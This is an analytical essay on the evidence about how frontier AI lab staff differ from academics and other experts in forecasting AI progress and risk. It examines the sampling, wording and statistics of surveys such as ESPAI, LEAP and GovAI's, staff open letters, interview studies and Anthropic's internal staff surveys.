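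Leaders and staff also seem to disagree about some things. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. It reported that rank-and-file employees worried that internal systems were becoming too powerful to release safely, and were starting to suspect that their leaders cared more about winning the race. Todd did not score ordinary lab staff as a separate group, so his results cannot show whether they would have scored higher than other AI experts.

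The period also favoured optimists, because someone who always predicts fast progress will do well when progress is fast, even without inside knowledge. The engineer in Newport's story would have scored very badly in 2023. A better test would check whether insiders predicted setbacks, such as delayed models or methods that stopped working, before outsiders did.

How accurate a forecast looks can also depend on when it is checked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed ESPAI's 2016 forecasts about six years later, soon after ChatGPT came out, and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". By 2026, the ESPAI forecasts on mathematics looked decades too slow.

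In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described this forecast sceptically in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The Riemann proof is a striking success in one discipline, but the forecast covers most disciplines and its deadline has not yet passed.

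The records provide much more evidence about capabilities than about danger or social change. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. None of these records can show who is right about extinction.

### What a count of warnings can tell us

There is no good survey of lab staff, so people have used the staff's public statements. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If both are right, leaders understate their fears in public interviews, and a survey that reached mostly junior staff would underestimate the average concern in the company.

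This can be consistent with the view of employees who think their leaders care too much about winning. A leader can fear the technology and still believe that slowing down only their own lab would just help a rival. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible lab.

Coxon's claim is also hearsay from an unknown number of conversations, and people tend to share their fears with colleagues who seem likely to sympathise. Several lab employees supported him online, including Anna Wang of Anthropic, who said his view was common among her peers. Staff who disagreed had less reason to say so under a post that millions of people were reading.

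Goldman explains why such agreement can add less than it seems to. A second expert's support counts as evidence only if that expert would be more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong:

strength of the added evidence = P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

If a colleague would agree with a claim 90% of the time whether it was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement is no evidence for the claim. Lab staff who read the same internal documents and talk to each other every day are probably not that uncritical, but agreement among 20 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 people who reached their views separately.

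"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, has far more supporters. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On the first day it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total later reached 1,386.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early estimate that divided each company's signatures by its LinkedIn employee count, giving 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind division. But LinkedIn listed 10,473 people at OpenAI, while Herald Business put its workforce at about 4,500, which would raise OpenAI's share to 7.8%. Jasmine Wang guessed that the 1,386 signatories were 8–10% of all frontier-lab employees, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The LinkedIn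 total for those three companies alone was above 26,000.

Even an exact employee count would not show how many staff agreed with the letter. Ignoring people who signed despite disagreeing, the relationship is:

share who sign = share who agree × share of those people who sign

If seven in ten Anthropic employees who agreed with the letter signed it, then 14% of the staff agreed, but if only one in ten signed, then 98% did. The signatures can't settle which is right, because those who did not sign include people who disagreed, never saw the letter, feared the consequences or thought it too weak. Comparisons between companies are uncertain for the same reason. Anthropic's higher percentage could mean that more of its staff agreed, or that they felt safer signing a letter their CEO had signed.

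The signatures also don't show what people believe about extinction. Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague, and Mowshowitz thinks this helped it attract more signatures. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found real disagreement in the signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because planning seemed better than panicking in a crisis. The letter does show that more than a thousand people at these companies, including some of the most senior, were willing to back a fairly modest request.

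An earlier petition shows that even a nearly complete count can be hard to interpret. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, according to Transformer. They may have admired Altman, feared for the company's future or felt pressure from colleagues, and we can't tell from the percentage how many signed for each reason.

The interviews at frominside.ai give much more detail about individual views than a signature can. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, recorded 22 current and former lab employees and had released 12 of the interviews by early October 2026. Smartmania reports that one participant, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Participants told Reuters that labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

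Palisade says its sample is not representative. It invited people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the 12, the former employee Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, although almost half the signatures on the pacing letter came from the company. Even if all 12 were deeply worried, they could be the only ones in a workforce of 14,000, or fewer than one person in a thousand.

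## Do industry and academic researchers answer differently?

There is no good survey of lab staff to compare with ESPAI, so the evidence on whether they would answer differently comes from comparisons of industry and academic respondents within the same survey, and from one interview study that reached people at frontier labs.

### The chance of very good and very bad outcomes

The largest survey with a comparison by sector is ESPAI 2023. Grace and colleagues report that industry and academic researchers had nearly the same medians on its question about five long-run outcomes of advanced AI.

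| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that the organisers' reputation did not drive the answers. Industry researchers were probably more likely than academics to recognise the organisers, but both groups had a median of 5% on the direct extinction questions, and every region checked had a median of at least 5%.

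Industry respondents look slightly more hopeful, but the difference is fragile. Their median was 12.75%, a figure hardly anyone would give as an answer, so it is probably the midpoint between two different answers. The middle of the group therefore probably lay between the popular answers of 10% and 15%, where one or two people can shift the median by several points.

Grace and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error for the sectors. If the comparison uses only the 369 respondents whose details they looked up, perhaps 70 or 80 of them worked in industry. The difference between the sectors in the share giving any particular answer would then have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

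Groups with equal medians can also differ in how many people give high estimates. Suppose a fifth of respondents worked in industry, and 46% of them gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10%, compared with 36% of academics. The overall share would be 38%, as ESPAI found. Both medians would still be 5% if most people who answered between 5% and 10% said exactly 5%.

There was a similar pattern by region. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median than others on the extinction questions, but the same median, 5%, for extremely bad outcomes. Industry and academic medians matched on both kinds of question, which is more reassuring, but the share of worried people could still differ by ten points between the two sectors.

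### When AI will match people

ESPAI 2023 has no published forecast dates broken down by sector. Grace and colleagues tested whether respondents' characteristics were associated with their forecasts. Most had no statistically significant association, and region was the exception they named for dates. They had also collected respondents' sector, so any difference between sectors was presumably too small or too uncertain to detect. They have released the anonymised answers, so anyone could calculate the dates for each sector if the file includes that information.

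The best available estimate comes from an older survey, which Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. In it, 289 conference authors forecast when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The team used regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant, to see what predicted the date by which each person thought this was 50% likely.

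Working in academia had a coefficient of 0.176, with a standard error of 0.177. Because the model used the logarithm of the number of years, the coefficient converts to a ratio:

academics' years ÷ industry researchers' years = e^0.176 ≈ 1.19

Academics put human-level AI about 19% further away than otherwise similar people in industry, but the 95% interval runs from 16% nearer to 69% further. If an industry researcher expected it in 40 years, the estimate for a comparable academic would be 48 years, but anything from 34 to 67 would fit the data.

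That range is wide partly because about 80% of respondents to the 2019 survey had academic posts, which probably left around 60 people in the comparison group. The estimate is equally compatible with no difference and with industry researchers expecting human-level AI a decade or more sooner. The answers also date from three years before ChatGPT, when the frontier labs were much smaller.

### Safety researchers stand further apart than industry does

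*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compares how academics, engineers and researchers in industry, and AI safety researchers rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Field did not publish the group sizes, but the averages fit groups of 55 academics, 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers. The last column below gives the estimated gap between industry and academia with a 95% margin, calculated from those sizes and the spread of answers across the whole survey.

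| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Industry minus academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | −0.25 ± 0.77 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | −0.11 ± 0.69 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | +0.41 ± 0.63 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | +0.30 ± 0.70 |
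| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | −0.22 ± 0.77 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | −0.43 ± 0.69 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | −0.24 ± 0.66 |

Every gap between industry and academic researchers' answers is smaller than its margin of error, and the gaps do not point in a consistent direction. Industry researchers were somewhat more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but less likely to call safety work a waste of time.

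Safety researchers' average on whether catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.70 points below that of academics, with a margin of error of about 0.94, so even a sample of seven shows a difference. Safety researchers from outside Field's fellowship may vary more in their answers. Still, a person's job within the field seems to predict these answers much better than whether they work for a company or a university.

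The groups also differed on when people should build AGI. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while answers from industry varied more. About 36% of industry respondents favoured rapid development, but with only 14 in the sample, that would be five people.

### What people at the labs said in interviews

None of these surveys separates frontier lab staff from the rest of industry. The interview study *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* does, but it covers only what happens when AI systems can do AI research themselves. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed seven researchers at frontier labs, four who had left such labs, nine academics, three people from other companies and two from non-profits.

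The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven came from a literature search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly improves itself). Eight came from related conference workshops. The other ten came through chain referral, where participants suggest others, and through contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme in AI safety. The interviewers asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which should have widened the range of opinion.

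Most of the lab researchers thought the path to automated AI research was fairly clear and would need only incremental improvements. The academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance.

Neither group was unanimous. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, while one lab researcher criticised the all-or-nothing picture of an intelligence explosion and expected a much more gradual change. Exceptions matter a lot in groups this small. If six of the seven lab researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

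The groups were closer on whether automating AI research is dangerous. Of the 25 participants, 20 named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics must have done so. Almost everyone favoured rules that would make companies more transparent, but participants were divided on "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers.

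Lab researchers said they discussed these scenarios regularly at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics often said they had given the scenarios little thought, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised them at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some of the measured difference may therefore reflect what people feel comfortable telling an interviewer, and the gap might be smaller in an anonymous questionnaire.

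The selection of participants could bias the comparison either way. The academics recruited through the literature search or the workshops already worked on related topics, so typical academics may differ more from lab staff than these nine did. But some of the lab researchers may have been recruited through contacts in AI safety, and they may take self-improving AI more seriously than their colleagues. Field, Douglas and Krueger do not report how each group was recruited.

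The categories are also somewhat imprecise. Field alone developed the themes, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each participant's position from the transcript. According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected labs or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. The detailed results put only 10 of the 20 people with a clear view in that category, since six others gave mixed answers. The general contrast between the labs and the universities is probably real, because participants on both sides described it, but the study can't measure how large it is.

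### Why industry is a poor stand-in for lab staff

In the interviews, the five people from other companies and non-profits mostly saw major obstacles to automated AI research, which put them closer to the sceptical academics than to the lab researchers. This is the only direct evidence here on whether the rest of industry thinks like the labs. It suggests that the two groups think differently, but with only five people it is a hint at most.

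If lab staff differ from everyone else, an industry average will show only a fraction of the difference:

industry gap = lab share × lab gap + (1 − lab share) × gap for the rest of industry

Suppose that lab staff make up 20% of a survey's industry respondents, that they are 30 percentage points more likely than academics to give extinction a chance of at least 10%, and that the other industry respondents answer exactly as academics do. The industry figure would then be only 6 points above the academic one, which is too small a gap to detect in a comparison with a 13-point margin of error. Even in Pew Research Center's expert survey, where about 210 of the 1,013 respondents worked for private companies, the margin of error for comparing them with academics would be about 8 points. The similar medians in ESPAI are therefore weak evidence that lab staff agree with academics.

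Many researchers also work in both sectors. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that 80% of respondents worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% worked in both. Their regression counts a professor with a part-time job at a lab as an academic, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

Lab staff who appear in a survey of authors may not be typical of their colleagues. Safety researchers are probably overrepresented among them, which may make the group seem more worried about AI than lab staff in general. Those who still attend academic conferences may also share more of the academics' scepticism about rapid progress. A survey that included 50 published lab employees could therefore overstate both how worried lab staff are and how long they expect advanced AI to take.

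### Age, region and familiarity with safety arguments

If industry and academic researchers answer differently, the difference could come from their age, country or subfield rather than their employer. In the 2019 survey, a third of respondents were doctoral students, who make the academic group younger. Companies and universities may also recruit from different countries and work in different parts of the field.

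If lab staff expect AI sooner than academics do, a survey that leaves them out will give too late a forecast date. This coverage bias is the same size whether the gap comes from lab staff being younger or from something else. The cause does matter for predicting one group's answers from another's. If age explained the whole gap, young academics would be a reasonable guide to young lab staff.

Only the regression by Zhang and colleagues separates these factors for dates. When the model included only work-related characteristics, such as citations and familiarity with AI safety, academics' dates were about 9% further away than industry researchers'. Adding age, gender, region and question wording raised this gap to the 19% given above. Differences in age and region therefore don't seem to have created the gap, although the uncertainty is much larger than the change from 9% to 19%. The model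 included the conference that accepted each person's work but not their research topic, so subfield could still affect the gap.

Region was a stronger predictor than sector. Researchers with first degrees from Asia gave dates about 39% nearer than those with first degrees from North America. Question wording was a stronger predictor still. People asked to name a year for a given probability gave dates about 43% nearer than people asked to give a probability for a given year. (The paper puts these effects at 49% and 57%, apparently because it treats the logarithmic coefficients as percentages.) None of these effects would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested, but ESPAI found the same two patterns with much larger samples.

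However, regional differences are unlikely to hide or create a large gap between industry and academic respondents. ESPAI found an 11-year gap between respondents who had studied in Asia and others. If people who had studied in Asia made up 50% of industry respondents but only 35% of academics, that gap would make industry's average date earlier by less than two years.

For policy questions, where someone studied may matter more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports another part of the 2019 survey, in which researchers rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was to manage various AI problems. Reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China scored 2.26 among people who had studied in China and 1.59 among those who had studied in Europe. Someone comparing an American lab with European universities could easily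 mistake a gap like this for an effect of working at a lab.

Familiarity with safety arguments seems to affect answers about danger more than answers about dates. ESPAI respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a moderately higher median extinction risk. In Field's survey, 15% of people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. In the 2019 regression, people more familiar with AI safety gave slightly later dates, but the effect could not be distinguished from zero.

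Familiarity with AI safety is also a poor variable to adjust for. Someone may read about AI safety because they are already worried, or because colleagues at a lab talk about it every day. In the second case, comparing lab staff only with equally familiar academics would remove part of the effect of working at a lab.

### The likely difference for each kind of question

The evidence is strongest on the pace of progress, where the interviews and the 2019 regression both suggest that academics expect slower change than industry researchers do. The OpenAI staff vote on AGI also supports this. There is no good evidence about which group considers advanced AI more dangerous.

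| Question | Industry compared with academics | Lab staff compared with academics |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will match people at most or all work | About 16% sooner, but anywhere from 41% sooner to 19% later | Probably sooner, by an unknown amount |
| Whether AI will soon automate AI research | Too few people to tell | More likely to see a clear path, by an unknown amount |
| Chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Same median of 5%; a gap of ten points in the share giving at least 10% is possible | Direction unknown |
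| Chance of an extremely good outcome | Slightly higher, with a median of 12.75% against 10% | Unknown |
| Whether catastrophic risks are overstated | 0.30 points more agreement on a five-point scale, give or take 0.70 | Probably depends on the job, with safety staff agreeing much less |
| Rules for AI companies | Too few people to tell | Broad support for transparency in both groups |

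## What happens when surveys invite lab staff?

Lab staff make up only a small part of industry, so an industry average is a poor guide to their views. Several survey organisers have therefore targeted lab staff specifically, either by inviting employees by name or by asking a contact at the lab to pass on a questionnaire.

### Recruiting through contacts

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions about existential risk to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues. The post *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* reports 44 responses. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. At five other organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, a representative forwarded the survey to everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of work on them.

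Having a contact inside the lab forward the survey gets round the lack of a public list, but it lets the contact choose who counts as an expert. An engineer who trained OpenAI's largest models would probably have received the survey only if they had also studied the models' long-run effects. Forwarding was also slow, and some people did not receive the survey until two weeks into the 23 days it was open.

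On average, respondents gave about a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. They gave about a 40% chance of the same outcome because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Both figures are far above ESPAI's 5% median from 2022, but they are means, and the questions also covered outcomes short of extinction.

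These answers are not a reliable guide to the views of lab staff, because only two of the seven groups worked at labs. One reader tried to predict the results for each organisation but found respondents' affiliations too uncertain for the predictions to mean much. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, another reader suggested why the answers might differ from earlier estimates. Random noise might have played a part, people with lower estimates might be more willing to publish them under their own names, and knowing that Bensinger was asking might have influenced respondents.

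The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, had far more success getting answers from labs in its 2023 survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Schuett and colleagues (2023) chose organisations in each sector, then experts within them, and then added some individuals from elsewhere. They invited 92 people and 51 answered, of whom 25 worked at labs, a category that included Microsoft and Meta. No other outside survey covered here has both a larger number and a larger share of lab staff.

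Respondents rated 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and on average 85% of respondents agreed with each statement. Agreement was 98% for several practices, including assessing a model's risks before releasing it and letting outside auditors test it.

Lab staff agreed most, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues report that the gap between lab staff and academics was highly significant, but their test exaggerates the certainty. They used a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every answer in one group with every answer in the other and counts how often the first is higher. The 25 lab staff and 13 academics form only 325 pairs of people, yet the reported count is 325,295. The test must therefore have compared individual ratings, as if one person's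 50 answers came from 50 different people.

A test on each person's average score might still find a difference. The 0.38-point gap would be statistically significant if those averages had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.4 points, but not if the standard deviation were 0.6.

### Could the choice of invitees explain the agreement?

Nonresponse cannot explain the strongest results. Where agreement was 98%, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed, and they would still be a majority of the 92 people invited even if all 41 non-respondents disagreed. Academics and people in civil society also agreed with most of the practices, so the large number of lab staff cannot explain the agreement.

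The choice of invitees is a more serious problem because it affected every sector. Schuett and colleagues sought people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge that their list probably leaned towards experts they knew. People who have spent years arguing for risk assessments are unlikely to oppose them in a survey. While the survey was open, GovAI also invited the same 92 people to a workshop on implementing such practices and reminded attendees to take the survey.

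Of the 33 respondents who let GovAI publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. The DeepMind group included Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, both known for their safety research. The other 13 lab respondents remain anonymous, and some of them may have worked at OpenAI. Still, the lab average mostly reflects the views of people who work on safety and governance, so it is weak evidence of what the engineers who train the models think.

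The wording also made it easy to agree. The statements mentioned no costs or deadlines, and some described things that labs already did or had promised to do. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they see this as useful because it identifies ideas that others can make concrete.

GovAI's choice of invitees and wording probably raised agreement from a majority to near unanimity. In Field's survey, academics mostly disagreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Most of them were not safety researchers, so some sympathy for safety measures extends beyond the group GovAI invited. But no result in Field's survey comes close to 98% agreement.

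Despite their high average, lab staff also supported some statements less than other respondents did. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, while everyone else averaged 1.9. They averaged 0.5 on notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, compared with 1.5 for academics. Both practices would restrict lab staff's own employers. But lab staff were more willing than academics to let researchers from rival labs examine a model before release (1.2 against 0.3). None of these differences is statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that staff were protecting their companies.

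### Wider lists, fewer lab staff

Surveys that sampled more widely have had much less success recruiting people from industry. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about 27 ways to reduce risks that could spread through a whole society, such as failures of critical infrastructure. They chose people for influential publications, leadership roles or participation in major AI conferences. People working in industry made up 17.2% of the 303 invited and 7.9% of the 76 who responded.

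About 52 people in industry received an invitation and six answered, a response rate of about 12%, compared with 28% for everyone else. The industry category covers all of industry, so some of the six may not have worked at a frontier lab.

Respondents thought many of the measures would reduce risk. Depending on the type of risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that outside audits before release would reduce it, and between 70% and 91% said the same about reporting safety incidents. The audit figures are lower than GovAI's 98%, but GovAI asked whether labs should commission audits, and people can agree with that while doubting that audits would prevent, say, a biological attack. Respondents to both surveys rated outside audits and risk assessments among the best options, so that finding does not depend on having many lab staff in the sample.

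The lack of industry respondents matters more for another result, that at least 91% of respondents treated each measure as technically feasible. Uuk and colleagues measured this by letting people mark a measure as not yet feasible, so some who didn't mark it may not have known whether it was feasible. The people best placed to know are those who would have to build the filters or remove a dangerous ability from a model, and very few of them took part. Uuk and colleagues list insufficient industry representation among the study's limitations.

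*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recruited participants in even more ways. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The organisers emailed people from a database they had built, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form on which anyone could put themselves forward, and approached others through professional networks. Two years in a relevant role at an AI research lab was enough to qualify, so lab staff did not need to have published anything.

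The study ended up with 272 experts, 227 of whom named a type of employer. Of those 227, nine (4%) worked at frontier AI companies and another 30 (13%) worked at other companies. The survey therefore looks reasonably strong on industry, at 17%, even though it included very few lab staff.

Even those nine did not answer every question, because participants rated the severity of a risk only if they had expertise in it. Each risk had between 34 and 163 experts. If lab staff were spread evenly, a risk with 34 experts would have had one or two from labs.

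The rounds could also have hidden a distinctive view among lab staff. After each round, participants saw how the whole group had answered and could revise their own ratings, so lab staff who began with an unusual opinion may have moved towards the majority. They could also have persuaded others by explaining their reasons, but the comments were anonymous, so nobody would have known that a point came from inside a lab.

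The participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. They assigned most of the responsibility for preventing harm to governments and regulators and to developers of general-purpose AI. Very few participants worked for those developers, so the result is mainly an outside view of the labs. The judgment could still be right, since companies have an obvious interest in sharing the blame. The study lists a different bias among its limitations, which is that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

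Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recruited participants for *Studying People to Study AI* mainly from attendees of a conference on safe and ethical AI that draws people from universities, companies, non-profits and governments. They also posted an open call on social media and searched for people who had written influential papers. Seven of their 93 respondents (7.5%) worked in industry, while 71% worked or studied at universities. Only one of the 17 people they interviewed in depth worked in industry.

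The survey mainly found that researchers value studies of how AI affects real people more than they carry them out, mostly for lack of time and money. Technical researchers valued such studies less than social scientists did. Lab staff might have described different obstacles, since their employers have money and millions of users but may not want the results published.

Bo and colleagues say that industry was under-represented relative to its influence, not necessarily relative to its numbers. Nobody knows what share of safety and ethics researchers work in industry, so 7.5% could be close to the true share. Even then, the survey would give little weight to the people whose decisions most affect which systems companies build.

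### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most systematic effort to include technical staff from frontier companies, through its repeated survey, LEAP. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) searched for people named as contributors to leading language models and for employees of the AI companies that had raised the most money. A large model's technical report can list hundreds of contributors, many of whom would never appear in a conference programme.

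LEAP also asks people where they work when they join, so someone the organisers found through an academic paper but who now works at a lab counts as industry. This helped raise the industry group to 76 of the panel's 339 experts.

Twenty of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so the number at frontier labs may be slightly lower. Another 21 worked for other leading or well-funded AI companies or had contributed to a leading model. The organisers could find citation counts for only 59% of the industry group, compared with 95% of the computer scientists. Many of the other 41% have probably published little or nothing, and a survey of conference authors would have missed them.

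LEAP's full list included 1,640 people from industry, but only 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 9.4% of the computer scientists, economists and policy experts combined. Staff of the ten labs behind the most computationally demanding models made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of first-round respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the responses to raise that share to 16%.

A panel takes more of people's time than a single survey. Respondents typically spent 44 minutes on each monthly questionnaire, compared with about 16 minutes for ESPAI 2023. But the organisers also learn much more, since respondents explain their forecasts in writing and earn more if they prove accurate. Because the same people answer each time, the organisers can also tell whether a change in the results reflects a change in opinion or just different respondents. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and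 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats, for the first time, a question from the summer of 2025.

LEAP's first report gives results for industry as a whole but not for lab staff separately. It finds that the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts were small and rarely statistically significant. Only 20 people in the industry group, about a quarter, worked at the five leading companies, so their views could be quite different from the rest of the group's without moving its median far.

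A separate figure for lab staff would be most useful on subjects they know first-hand. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of questions on how AI will affect AI research and the companies that do it. On that topic, even 20 answers from people who see the work every day might be worth reporting, with a warning about the small sample.

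### The panel's median and the lab leaders

Murphy and colleagues conclude that the median expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of frontier labs, who have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Part of their evidence is a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the first version of the report, the average expert gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, the closest to some of the leaders' claims, and a 28% chance to the "slow" scenario, in which AI hardly improved.

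*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the blogger titotal, points out that LEAP asked respondents to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario had come closest to the truth, not how likely they themselves thought each scenario was. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would answer 20% for the rapid scenario while personally giving it no chance.

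titotal also thought that many respondents had probably misread the question, which was long and complicated. If so, some of the answers may be ordinary probabilities after all, and nobody can tell which. The organisers changed the report's wording but said that the problem did not affect its main findings. They had chosen the indirect form because they can score it in 2030 by asking the panel.

The panel's answers to other questions also suggest that it was more cautious than the lab leaders, and several of these forecasts have begun to look too cautious. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath test by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected it to reach 90% by then. It had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Only one of these seven famous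 mathematical problems had been solved when the panel answered. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified Anthropic's proof of a second, the Riemann hypothesis, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The lab leaders have therefore been more accurate on mathematics so far. The panel's forecasts for electricity use, self-driving taxis and AI's share of working hours cannot be checked for years. The results also do not show whether ordinary lab staff share their leaders' expectations or agree more with the rest of the panel.

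### Surveys that labs run on their own staff

A lab can avoid most of these problems because it has a list of its employees and can reach all of them. OpenAI asks its researchers how they use coding agents, and Anthropic has used staff opinion to help decide how dangerous a model is.

Anthropic's safety policy required stronger safeguards for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest internal users of its coding tool. None thought the model could do the whole job.

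For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. It again reported that none thought so, though a few had first answered that the model could already do this or might soon. Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had either applied an easier standard or become more doubtful on reflection.

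The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings, since "drop-in replacement" can mean several things. However, questioning only the people who said yes can lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. A fairer check would ask some of the people who said no the same questions. Someone other than the employer would also run it, because staff know that a yes could delay a product or make it more expensive to release.

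The samples are also tiny for companies with thousands of employees. If Anthropic had drawn 18 people at random and all had said no, as many as 15% of the workforce could still have believed the answer was yes. Anthropic instead chose heavy users, who know the model's weaknesses best but may also be the most enthusiastic about it. It has since released much stronger models, so neither result is strong evidence of what its systems can do today.

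The wording is also strict. Anyone who took the question literally would answer no even for a model that did 95% of a researcher's work, although such a model would change the company's research enormously. So the survey could get a result of zero even if staff believe that AI is speeding up their work a lot.

These surveys reach staff more easily than any outside organiser could, and they cover a subject staff know. Their weakness is that the company chooses the respondents, writes the question, interprets unclear answers and decides what to publish, while it has a product to release. A manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that labs have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and that people trust the labs too readily because they employ the best scientists. By the same reasoning, internal survey findings that went against the company's interest would be much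 stronger evidence than findings that suited it.

### Why the groups stay small

The last column below gives a rough margin of error for a result near 50% among lab or industry respondents. The calculation assumes that each group was a random sample. None of them was, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Answers | From labs or industry | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
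| Bensinger, 2021 | Safety and lab researchers, mostly through contacts | 44 | Labs, number unclear | Unknown |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Experts chosen by name | 51 | 25 at labs | 20 points |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | Recognised experts in several fields | 76 | 6 in industry | 40 points |
| LEAP, 2025 | Prominent experts, including contributors to leading models | 339 | 20 at five leading companies | 22 points |
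| MIT Delphi study, 2026 | A database, referrals, volunteers and contacts | 272 | 9 at frontier companies | 33 points |
| Bo and colleagues, 2026 | Conference attendees, volunteers and authors | 93 | 7 in industry | 37 points |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5, 2025 | Its own staff, mostly heavy users | 18 | 18 at Anthropic | 23 points |

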